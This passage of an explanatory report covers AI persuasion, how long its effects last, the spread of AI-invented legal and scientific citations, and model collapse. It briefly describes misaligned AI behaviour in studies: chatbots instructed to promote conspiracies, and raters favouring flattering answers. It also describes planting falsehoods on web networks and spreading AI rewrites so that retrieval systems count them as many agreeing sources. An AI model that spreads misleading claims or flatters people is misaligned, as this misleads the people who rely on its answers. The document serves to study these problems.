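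Science, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems. Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told Science that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size, and the journal was still evaluating that claim when it issued the notice. The corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, followed in September 2026 and cover 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They again show a reduction of about 20%.

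Later experiments support the main finding, although several share authors with the original. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues reduce belief even when people think they are talking to a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which used Claude Sonnet 4, concluded that chatbots succeed despite the AI label, not because of it. In the task of judging sad and happy faces, by contrast, the label made people defer more often. People may defer to a machine on a visual task but not on a belief they care about. Related work extends the result to antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and to theories about current events (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing belief in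 conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*).

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected misconceptions in every group, but the correction was 28% smaller when participants first read that the model was biased against their party. Such warnings might also protect people from a chatbot's errors, but the experiment didn't test this.

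The same technique can spread falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI that informed people had no inherent persuasive advantage over AI that misled them, although debunking produced more of the large changes in belief. Correcting participants afterwards reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. An instruction to give only accurate information made the models much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards work when the model can recognise the claim as false, so they would not stop it from repeating an error that it treats as fact.

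### How long the effects last

Few experiments on AI conversations have gone back to participants after more than a few weeks. The ones that did give a mixed picture:

| Experiment | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), political opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect remained |
| Costello and colleagues (2024), conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | The effect remained |
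| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), political opinions | 5 to 10 months | The effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), charity donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The two-month result comes from the first of the two conspiracy experiments, which has 748 participants in the corrected data. AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but the difference was gone when participants got a new bonus months later.

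Most of the change in opinion seems to fade, but not at a constant rate. If the change shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% of it would remain after five months. In the 2026 experiment, about a seventh remained after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because the two political experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

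The correction of a conspiracy belief may last longer than a new political opinion because the person has learned specific reasons to doubt the theory. People might also keep believing a wrong fact, since they have no reason to revisit it until they encounter a contradiction. But none of these experiments tested what people believed weeks after reading an ordinary answer with a single mistake in it.

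### What people tell others

Even a lasting false belief stays with one person unless they repeat it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts after their conversations. Debunking a conspiracy had a large positive effect on what people wrote, while promoting one had little effect. If this holds outside the experiment, accurate AI answers spread further than false ones.

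Reluctance to share false claims may not extend to everyday errors. People may hesitate to post a conspiracy theory because others will judge them for it, but repeating an outdated benefit rate or a wrong registration deadline isn't embarrassing. Someone who believes such an error might pass it on whenever the subject comes up. Mock posts also don't measure what people would say in private or copy into a school essay or a work report.

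### Meeting the same error many times

Most experiments involve one conversation, but people can encounter a persistent error repeatedly, in several chatbots and in search summaries. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. An error repeated in the same form should therefore become more believable, though later repetitions usually add less than the first few.

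Repetition can also make up for forgetting. Suppose each encounter with an error raises someone's belief in it by 10 points, and 40% of any rise remains a month later. With one encounter a month, the belief eventually moves between about 7 points above its starting level just before each encounter and about 17 points above it just after. A single encounter would leave less than half a point after four months.

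Random and persistent errors also affect beliefs differently. Someone who asks system R the same question again a month later will probably get the right answer, while someone who asks system P again will get the same wrong answer, which reinforces the false belief.

Corrections from other sources help, but researchers disagree about how well they work for scientific misinformation, partly because they disagree about what counts as success. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends a measure that compares how much a correction reduces a false belief with how much of it remains. For example, if people who never saw a false claim rate their belief in it at 20 on a 100-point scale, people who saw it rate theirs at 80, and people who saw both the claim and a correction rate theirs at 50, then the correction removed 30 points and left 30. It scores zero on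 this measure, even though it reduced the false belief. The belief may rise again if these people see the error in another AI answer, so one correction may not be enough while the chatbot keeps repeating it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues couldn't tell from their experiments whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and they leave that question for future work. Evidence covering several years is also missing. They followed up after five to ten months, which they describe as longer than the one and two months in earlier work on AI persuasion. A study lasting several years would need a comparison group of people who rarely see AI answers. Such people are becoming harder to find, now that more than half of respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey see AI answers in their search results every week.

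## How errors enter published sources and return in later answers

A wrong answer usually stays in one conversation, but it can become a source for later answers if someone publishes it. This is recirculation, and it can happen in five steps:

1. A doctor who is writing a review article asks a chatbot for evidence that a supplement lowers blood pressure. The chatbot generates a reference to a trial that never took place.
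2. The doctor copies the claim and the reference into the article, and a journal publishes it.
3. A search engine indexes the article.
4. A patient asks another chatbot whether the supplement lowers blood pressure. The chatbot searches the web and retrieves the article.
5. The chatbot answers yes and cites the article.

A patient who follows the link will find a real article that makes the claim and gives a reference for it, but the claim's only support is the first chatbot's output.

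None of these steps requires a change to a model's parameters. In retraining, by contrast, new models learn from text that earlier ones wrote, and this can lead to model collapse. Recirculation can be much faster than retraining, because the error can return as soon as a search engine indexes the page. It is also easier to reverse, because a system that reads a corrected page can give a corrected answer the same day.

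Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "legitimacy laundering" for answers that seem authoritative because they draw on retrieved documents, even though those documents don't justify the conclusion. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, wrote about a later stage in the essay *When Errors Become Consensus*. Once enough papers, databases and AI systems have repeated a claim, it looks like the consensus of a field, although nobody has tested it again.

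People can spread a source invented by AI without using a chatbot themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026) describes a California custody dispute over an old Labrador in which one lawyer's filing cited two cases that an AI had made up. The opposing firm didn't notice and cited the same cases in its own filings, including a draft order that the judge signed.

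### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, collects court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. His database had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number per quarter fell during the year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

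Part of the fall may only reflect the time it takes to find cases. Subtracting the quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so the database now has about 1,400 from before April. But the Los Angeles Times put its size at 1,174 on March 27, so Charlotin seems to have added about 200 of these cases since then. The figures for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

The number was still rising in Canada, where another database, Courtready.ca, listed 104 decisions for all of 2025 and 146 for 2026 up to late September, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). By November 4 its total was 284, and 230 of those decisions involved citations of nonexistent cases. People who represented themselves accounted for 83% of the decisions examined. In the United Kingdom, Lee (2026) counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October in *100 UK AI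 Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

These databases can include only the fabrications that somebody noticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material, and it leaves out mere allegations. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that thousands more fabrications may have escaped notice. The unnoticed ones matter most for recirculation because other lawyers can still copy them.

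An invented case becomes more dangerous when a judge cites it, because lawyers treat court orders as authority. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose temporary restraining order cited a nonexistent appeals decision, quoted invented passages of legislation and relied on declarations from fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated the injunction in the case and ordered the case moved to another judge. A state judge in Oklahoma acknowledged that one of his rulings cited two nonexistent cases after he used ChatGPT for research.

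Legal databases then have to decide how to display authorities that don't exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses this problem and cites a 2025 study in which leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents before answering. A lawyer who uses one AI tool to check another's citation may therefore miss the mistake.

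In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber argues that invented citations spread from one professional document to the next and gain legitimacy each time. The dog case is a clear example, but most of the routes he describes in his introduction are hypothetical. The databases count how often errors enter the courts, but not how often anyone cites them again.

### Invented references in scientific papers

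Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large catalogues of academic work and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, because of a garbled title or an unusual source, so the researchers did not treat every failure as an invention. They took the share of failures before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess above it. In August 2025 the excess was:

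| Collection | Share of references | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles, mostly biomedical) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most were scattered across many papers, so rejecting a few very poor manuscripts would leave most of them in place. When invented references named real researchers, those researchers had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references, and their familiar names probably make the fakes harder to spot.

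A second audit reached a much lower figure. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of the biomedical papers they examined from 2023 to early 2026. (Retraction Watch gives the first number as 4,406, apparently by transposing two digits.) The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

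About one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references that Topaz's team could verify was invented. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about one in 370. Their figure is from a later date, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Topaz's team judged references one by one and excluded the more than a fifth that it could not verify, which may include many of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole excess of unmatched references, which could include real works if those also became harder to match after 2022. They consider their estimate a lower bound. In both audits, the rate began to climb steeply in mid-2024.

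Smaller studies also found a recent rise in invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the latest conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education and called them "relatively rare in absolute terms".

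Existing checks stop only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, although the manuscripts that moderators reject contain them 4.5 times as often as those they accept. The researchers also found that journals do no better, as 85.3% of the invented references in 2,241 biology preprints remained in the published versions.

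Courts have an advantage in catching fake citations because an opposing lawyer has a reason to look up each case, and a judge can fine a lawyer who cited a nonexistent one. Few people have a similar incentive to check a paper's reference list.

Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. This is sensible for an old book that no catalogue lists, but an invented title would also pass if enough authors had copied it.

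A sentence can be true even if its reference is invented, and it can cite a real work that doesn't support it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations of real works are a bigger problem than invented references (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Nobody can yet detect such citations reliably.

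### How much new text AI writes

Researchers can check whether a reference exists, but they have no equally definite way to check whether AI wrote most other text. To estimate how much of the web AI has written, they use detectors, programs that judge from a text's wording whether a machine produced it. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on English-language articles from a public archive of the web, and estimated that AI had written about half of those published since late 2024. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT's release. It missed very few of the articles that Graphite had generated as a test, but it might miss a larger share of AI text that people have edited or that other models wrote.

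Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff estimated in 2024 that about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles contained substantial AI text. They had set their detectors to flag 1% of older articles, which people almost certainly wrote. The true share was therefore about 4% if the detectors caught every AI article, or about 5% if they missed a fifth of them. Both estimates are old for this field, and the shares have probably changed since.

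Neither estimate measures errors. Hu discloses using Claude and ChatGPT to improve the language of his essay, so a detector might flag it even though the arguments are his own. Conversely, a journalist who rewrites a chatbot's false claim in their own words produces a human-written page that contains an AI error.

The amount of AI text on the web also differs from the amount that chatbots retrieve, and an unread page has no effect until a search engine shows it to a reader or a model. Graphite found that people had written most of the articles that ranked in Google's results.

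### When generated articles become input for new ones

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated what happens when AI text does rank well. A system answered questions from a collection of documents, and the researchers added its answers to the collection before the next round. Over the rounds, generated text displaced human text in the search rankings. The answers' average accuracy stayed fairly stable, but that can happen even while a problem grows on a few questions. According to Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, a 2026 follow-up called *Breaking the Spiral* linked the build-up of wrong documents to persistent failures on particular questions.

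Liu's own experiment, from October 2026, followed individual false claims through five rounds of articles. It used 12 facts, each with a false alternative. For example, one fact was that NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, and the false version placed it in Houston. In every round, four models (Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each wrote two short articles about every fact. The material they worked from always included six items with the false version and two with the true one.

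After two rounds, Liu split the experiment into two branches. In one, the writers also read the two articles their branch had produced in the previous round. In the other, they instead read outside material of the same length, again with three false accounts for every true one. Apart from chance, any difference between the branches should therefore come from feeding generated articles back to the writers.

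A writer can state a false claim, attribute it to others, or reject it. For example, a writer might report that the briefing took place in Houston, that most posts place it in Houston while others place it in Washington, or that Houston is wrong. A later writer can pick up the false claim from any of these versions because each contains it in full, but only the rejection includes the correction.

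| Final articles, out of 96 in each branch | Outside material | Earlier articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorsed it as true | 22 | 14 |
| Rejected it | 15 | 18 |
| Adopted the correct version | 25 | 22 |

When articles were fed back as input, the false claims persisted more often but in more cautious wording. The number of articles that contained the Houston claim without rejecting it rose from six of eight to all eight, while the number endorsing it fell from two to none. Counting only endorsements would make this look like an improvement.

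The evidence that complete false claims increased is stronger than the evidence that endorsements fell. The 95% interval for the increase in complete false claims runs from 2 to 14 percentage points. For endorsements it runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 6, so the drop may be due to chance. Kimi accounts for six of the seven additional articles with a false claim. The other three models together went from 68 to 69 out of 72, so they had little room to get worse.

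The experiment was small, with two writers in each simulated community. The writers received three false accounts for every true one and could not look anything up, which explains why false claims were so common even without recirculation. The judges were GLM and Qwen models, from the same families as two of the four writers. Both judges found the same pattern, though Qwen counted fewer complete false claims (79 and 84). Liu also checked samples by hand. The result shows that recirculation can preserve a claim while the wording becomes more careful, but it does not measure how often this happens on the real web.

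### Falsehoods planted for AI systems to find

Some people publish falsehoods hoping that AI systems will repeat them. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspected that they were meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

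Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this explanation later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In their test of four chatbots, about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to sites in the network, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mostly in answers about subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few good pages, rather than successful manipulation.

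The two rates are hard to compare, because some of NewsGuard's prompts invite a false answer. A repeated claim also doesn't prove that the network was the source, since the same story may be on other Russian sites. A link to one of the network's pages is better evidence because it shows that the chatbot found the page, but it doesn't show that the publisher wrote the page for chatbots.

The two explanations can both be true. Planting false claims works best where there is a void in reliable coverage, and inventing an event creates such a void because no reliable outlet has yet written about it. Full Fact's before-and-after test fits this account, since many wrong answers disappeared once a fact check was online. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Search companies should exclude the network if the problem is the number of pages it publishes. If the problem is the void, publishing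 an accurate page would do more, because another network could still fill the void after the first was excluded.

AI-generated text makes it easier to plant a story. Liu points out that someone who keeps supplying a story, along with AI rewrites of it, can make it appear under the names of many different publishers. A system that treats each page as separate evidence will count a hundred rewrites as a hundred sources in agreement, even though they all come from one source.

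### Removing an error after publication

A published error remains until someone finds it and the publisher acts. Both can take years. When Topaz's team did its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with invented references, some of which dated from 2023.

Editors also disagree about what action to take. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract every paper with invented references, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz would retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions, as they may be in one paper where 18 of 30 references seem to be fake. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, and he considers a correction more proportionate if those are incidental. A correction would preserve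 sound results, but it has to reach everyone who has already used the invented reference.

Corrections often fail to reach later works that repeat an error. Hu cites a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease, which a journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Eleven years later, authors were still citing it positively in more than 100 papers, reviews and other works, and almost none mentioned the retraction. This happened before chatbots were common, so AI was not the cause. But a chatbot that retrieves one of those later works will find the claim without the retraction notice.

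After a publisher corrects an error, a chatbot may still receive the old text until a search engine reads the page again. The delay depends on how often the search engine visits the site, so a major newspaper's correction usually reaches chatbots sooner than one on an obscure page. If the correction is on a separate page, the page with the error stays online, and a search may return only that page.

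Copies of an error also have to be corrected, because correcting one page may achieve little while others repeat it. In a second experiment, Liu edited the earlier articles before giving them to new writers. In nearly half of them, Liu could replace the false detail with a vague phrase such as "one location", and the rest stayed unchanged. Of the 48 new articles based on the original set, 35 contained the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 36 based on the edited set. One model still wrote that "most community posts place the event in Houston", because the other material continued to name the city.

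Better source records could help with the copies. Topaz's team wants indexing services to attach a warning to a bad reference so that it travels with every citation. Liu suggests that retrieval systems record which pages derive from which, and count several rewrites of one account as one source. Some of the tools exist, including a database of retractions and a label that tells readers whether a paper has changed, but Hu describes their adoption as patchy and says that AI models remain largely outside the system. (He is involved in two industry initiatives that aim to change this.)

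Catching the errors before publication would take less work, and Topaz's team recommends that publishers check references automatically before peer review. The main obstacle is false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' first search failed to find 4.9% of all references. In most collections, that was several times the share of references that were invented, so an editor who relied on the search would mostly be querying real works. Two rounds of automatic cleaning reduced the failures to 1.54%, and the search in Google Scholar removed more. A journal could ask authors for a working link to each remaining reference, since finding one takes a minute for a real paper and is much harder for a paper that doesn't exist.

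## Training new models on text written by earlier ones

Language models now write some of the web text that developers train on, so a new model can learn an error from an older one and may repeat it in its own output. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or variety when this cycle repeats over many generations of models.

### What researchers mean by collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Most of these definitions describe one of three changes: a model's error on human text grows, rare content disappears while common content survives, or the output loses variety until the model writes nearly the same thing every time.

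Whether a result counts as model collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while others saw no collapse in the same graph because the error had stopped rising.

### The experiment in Nature

The best-known evidence comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into short blocks, had the model generate a continuation of each block, and trained the next model on these continuations. That model generated the training set for the one after it, and so on. The researchers ran the chain five times.

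When researchers trained each model on text from the previous one and kept none of the original articles, later models predicted those articles less well. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Schaeffer and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the experiment, the error rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation's training, performance fell only slightly.

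The later models mostly wrote text that the first model would have given a high probability, so variety shrank. But they also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced, so retraining had created new errors as well as removing rare content.

### Replacing the old text or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the damage depends on discarding the older data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error rose from one generation to the next. When the new stories were added to the originals and everything written since, the error stayed level or fell in every model they tried.

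Accumulation also gives later models more text to learn from, which could explain the difference. To test this, the researchers let the training set grow just as fast but filled it entirely with newly generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories helped in addition to any benefit from having more text.

The "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the variety of human writing would survive. Accumulation was also less effective with a model that generated pictures of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

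### The same comparison in linear regression

Linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, is simple enough to solve exactly. The first model learns the weights from T samples of real data with *d* features, where each outcome includes random noise with variance σ². It then generates new outcomes for the same inputs, again with noise, and the next model learns from those. The first model's expected squared error, leaving out the noise that no model could predict, is:

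FIRST ERROR = σ² × *d* / (T − *d* − 1)

With 10 features, 111 samples and a noise variance of 1, this is 10/100, or 0.10.

If each generation's output replaces the previous training data, every new model inherits its predecessor's error and adds an equally large one of its own. The error after *n* generations is therefore *n* times the first model's error, so if the first model has an error of 0.10, the tenth has an error of 1.00.

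If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up half of the second model's training set, a third of the third model's and a tenth of the tenth model's. Its noise therefore moves the weights less each time. The error is squared, so the effect shrinks with the square of the generation number:

ERROR = FIRST ERROR × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²)

After ten generations, the sum in brackets is 1.55 and the error is 0.155. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, even though the share of real data falls toward zero.

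| Training data for each new model | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 1.00 | 10.0 | None |
| As much data as with accumulation, all from the newest model | 0.29 | 0.52 | None |
| All batches so far, including the real data | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.164 |

These formulas assume that a weighted sum is the right kind of model, that the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that there are at least two more samples than features. The inputs and the batch size stay the same in every generation, and the noise is independent between batches.

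The formulas also give an average over many imaginary chains of models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects that a developer trains only one chain and can infer little about it from the average. Accumulation does not protect every kind of model, either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast despite accumulation.

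### Errors that all point the same way

The limit of 1.64 holds because independent errors partly cancel. The formula that Gerstgrasser and colleagues derive for the weights can be used to work out what happens to persistent errors, which do not cancel.

An error in the original data does not diminish if later models copy it faithfully. Keeping the original text in the training data while adding model-written text also keeps the original mistakes, such as the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

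An error grows if every generation adds it again. Suppose that every batch, including the first, pushes one of the weights up by 0.1. With accumulation, the total push is 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is 0.29 after ten generations and 0.52 after a hundred, with no upper limit. The squared error is 0.09 after ten generations and 0.27 after a hundred, by then larger than the error from noise. With replacement, the squared error would reach 1.00 after ten generations. Accumulation therefore slows the growth of a repeated error but does not stop it. A similar push could occur in practice if raters consistently prefer flattering answers and the resulting text enters the next training set.

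The way a model chooses its words can also strengthen an error. In the earlier example, 70% of the sentences on a subject repeat a misconception and the rest correct it. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that if a simple kind of model writes in proportion to what it has read, the expected share stays the same. With 1,000 sentences on the subject, the actual share drifts at random by about 1.4 percentage points per generation. But if the model always picks the most probable answer and its output replaces the old text, the correction is gone after one generation. If the old text is kept and each generation adds an equal batch, 3% of the sentences still contain the correction after ten generations.

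### How rare facts disappear

Rare content can disappear even if a model has no preference for common content. If a statement makes up a share *p* of the text, and the next training set contains M statements drawn at random in the same proportions, then:

CHANCE THAT THE STATEMENT IS MISSING = (1 − *p*)ᴹ

A fact that appears once in the old text has about a 37% chance of being left out of the new text, whether the text has a thousand statements or a trillion. If each generation's text replaces the last, a missing fact cannot return. By the tenth generation, the chance that a fact has disappeared is about 84% if it started with one mention, 18% if it started with ten and practically zero if it started with a hundred. These figures are optimistic because models often fail to learn a fact they have read only once.

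In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured such losses in simple models that predict each word mainly from the two before it. The first model learned from part of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later model learned from its predecessor's output, in some cases mixed with fresh passages from the book. Words outside the 1,000 most common counted as rare. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts human text less well.

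| Training data for each new model | Rare words left after 12 generations | Perplexity compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|
| No human text | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All past text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

Random sampling alone predicted the share of rare words to within 3 percentage points in every generation. The last row shows 100% because the original text never leaves the training set. The higher perplexity in that row shows that a model can get worse at predicting human text even when no word has disappeared.

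After ten generations without human text, OPT-125m had kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% predicted from sampling alone. According to Le, it probably kept more than predicted because each generation started again from the same pretrained parameters, which already contained knowledge of rare words.

### Text that goes out of date

An archive of human text preserves old facts but doesn't supply new ones. Le compares this problem to Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of social learning. Copying other people takes less effort than finding something out, so it spreads. But when the world changes, copied knowledge goes out of date. Copying keeps spreading until the population is no better off than one in which everybody learns for themselves.

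To test whether models have the same problem, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Between model generations, each person had a fixed chance of moving. OPT-125m learned where they lived from a mix of 30% fresh statements and 70% statements by the previous model. Some chains of models restarted from the pretrained parameters each generation, while others continued from the previous model's parameters. For comparison, a third group learned only from fresh statements.

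| Chain | Right city, nobody moves | Right city, 40% move each generation | Former city, 40% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts from pretrained parameters | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Continues from the previous model | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| Only fresh statements | 55% | 53% | At most 3% |

The chain that kept its parameters did best when nobody moved, because it could add to what it had already learned. When people moved, it gave the most outdated answers. The model and the invented facts were very simple. The errors still resemble the outdated benefit rate that Full Fact got from several chatbots, but old pages by human writers could explain that case just as well. Le also models what happens if people stop finding things out because they can ask an AI, which would reduce the supply of new text.

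### One model or many

In practice, models from several companies learn from each other's text. Hodel and West simulated this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round of training, they pooled and shuffled all the copies' output, then divided it among them for the next round.

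A single model had the best average score over the first two or three rounds because it had all the original text. Over ten rounds, a group of four did best. A group of 16 started badly, with only a sixteenth of the text for each model, but improved over time. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, the single model deteriorated more and the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round helped the single model most, but the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds.

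One possible explanation is that a model learns little from its own output, while another model's output may contain information it has lost. The benefit depends on the models being different, since adding nearly identical models did not prevent collapse. Commercial chatbots often give the same wrong answers, so five companies' models may offer less protection than five independent models would. The scores also measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, which is only indirect evidence about false statements.

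*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models mathematically and finds that collapse depends on the stability of the sources. In its framework, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources, but a model collapses if unstable output reaches it, even through several other models.

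### What filters keep and remove

Developers usually filter text before training on it. Riis shows mathematically that the outcome depends on what the filter selects for. If people publish whatever the models typically write, the text gradually loses any structure that extends beyond the few words a simple model uses at a time. If they choose text for its quality, correctness or novelty, deeper structure can survive. The proof covers models that predict the next word from a short run of preceding words, and Riis doesn't claim that modern chatbots follow the same equations.

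Le's experiments show how a plausible filter can do harm. Keeping only the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most probable preserved 5% of the rare words, compared with 57% for a random half. The filter removed unusual text, which would include rare facts. In the simple models, a filter that favoured rare words saved more of them but also kept the mistakes around them, so perplexity rose faster.

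Filtering generated text with external checks is more promising. A computer can run a generated program and keep it only if it passes its tests, or keep a worked solution only if the final answer is right. A model trained on the selected examples can then improve, because the check adds information that the model's output lacked. Le did not test such filters and relies on earlier studies, one of which found that a verifier can improve a model only up to the verifier's own level. If an AI judge makes the same factual error as a chatbot, that error will pass into the next training set. Automatic checks are also much easier to build for mathematics than for a biography or a benefit rate.

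Even accurate filters can remove useful training data. Riis points out that if only successful proofs and working programs reach the public, later models have fewer failed attempts from which to learn how people find and correct mistakes.

### How realistic the alarming forecasts are

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming forecasts depend on conditions that don't match how developers work. Developers don't delete existing web text after training a model. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and filtering has improved. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error if generated text accumulates alongside human text.

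Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long total collapse would take in the simplest model, where each generation replaces the last. The time is proportional to the amount of data, and with all existing public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing even the start of collapse. This is reassuring only about total collapse, because a fact mentioned once still has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation. They expect some rare content to disappear, but don't know how much or how fast.

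The two sides disagree less than headlines suggest. Shumailov and colleagues warned about training indiscriminately on generated text and recommended preserving access to human data. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already collected such data. Those collections answer the concern that models will forget, but they will not include facts that emerge later.

### What current models show

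The newest models show no general collapse. The best scores on AA-Omniscience rose sharply between late 2025 and September 2026, even though AI seems to write a large share of new web articles. The generated text may still have done harm, because better filtering, more computing power and improved post-training could outweigh some damage, and an average score could rise while models lose the rarest facts. A clean test would compare two large models that differ only in whether their training text includes AI output.

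Outsiders can't run that test because developers rarely publish their training data in enough detail. Studying the public web can't replace the test, because the share of AI text in a training set could be much higher or lower than the share on the web. Developers discard much of what they collect, give some sources extra weight, and may add licensed text or examples they have generated on purpose.

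Even someone with access to a model's training data would struggle to measure how much of it AI wrote, because AI-written web pages are rarely labeled and detectors are unreliable. Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how to track generated content at scale, and suggest that AI companies share information about where text comes from. Without that information, a developer may know how much text its own models generated for training but can only estimate how much AI text came from the web.

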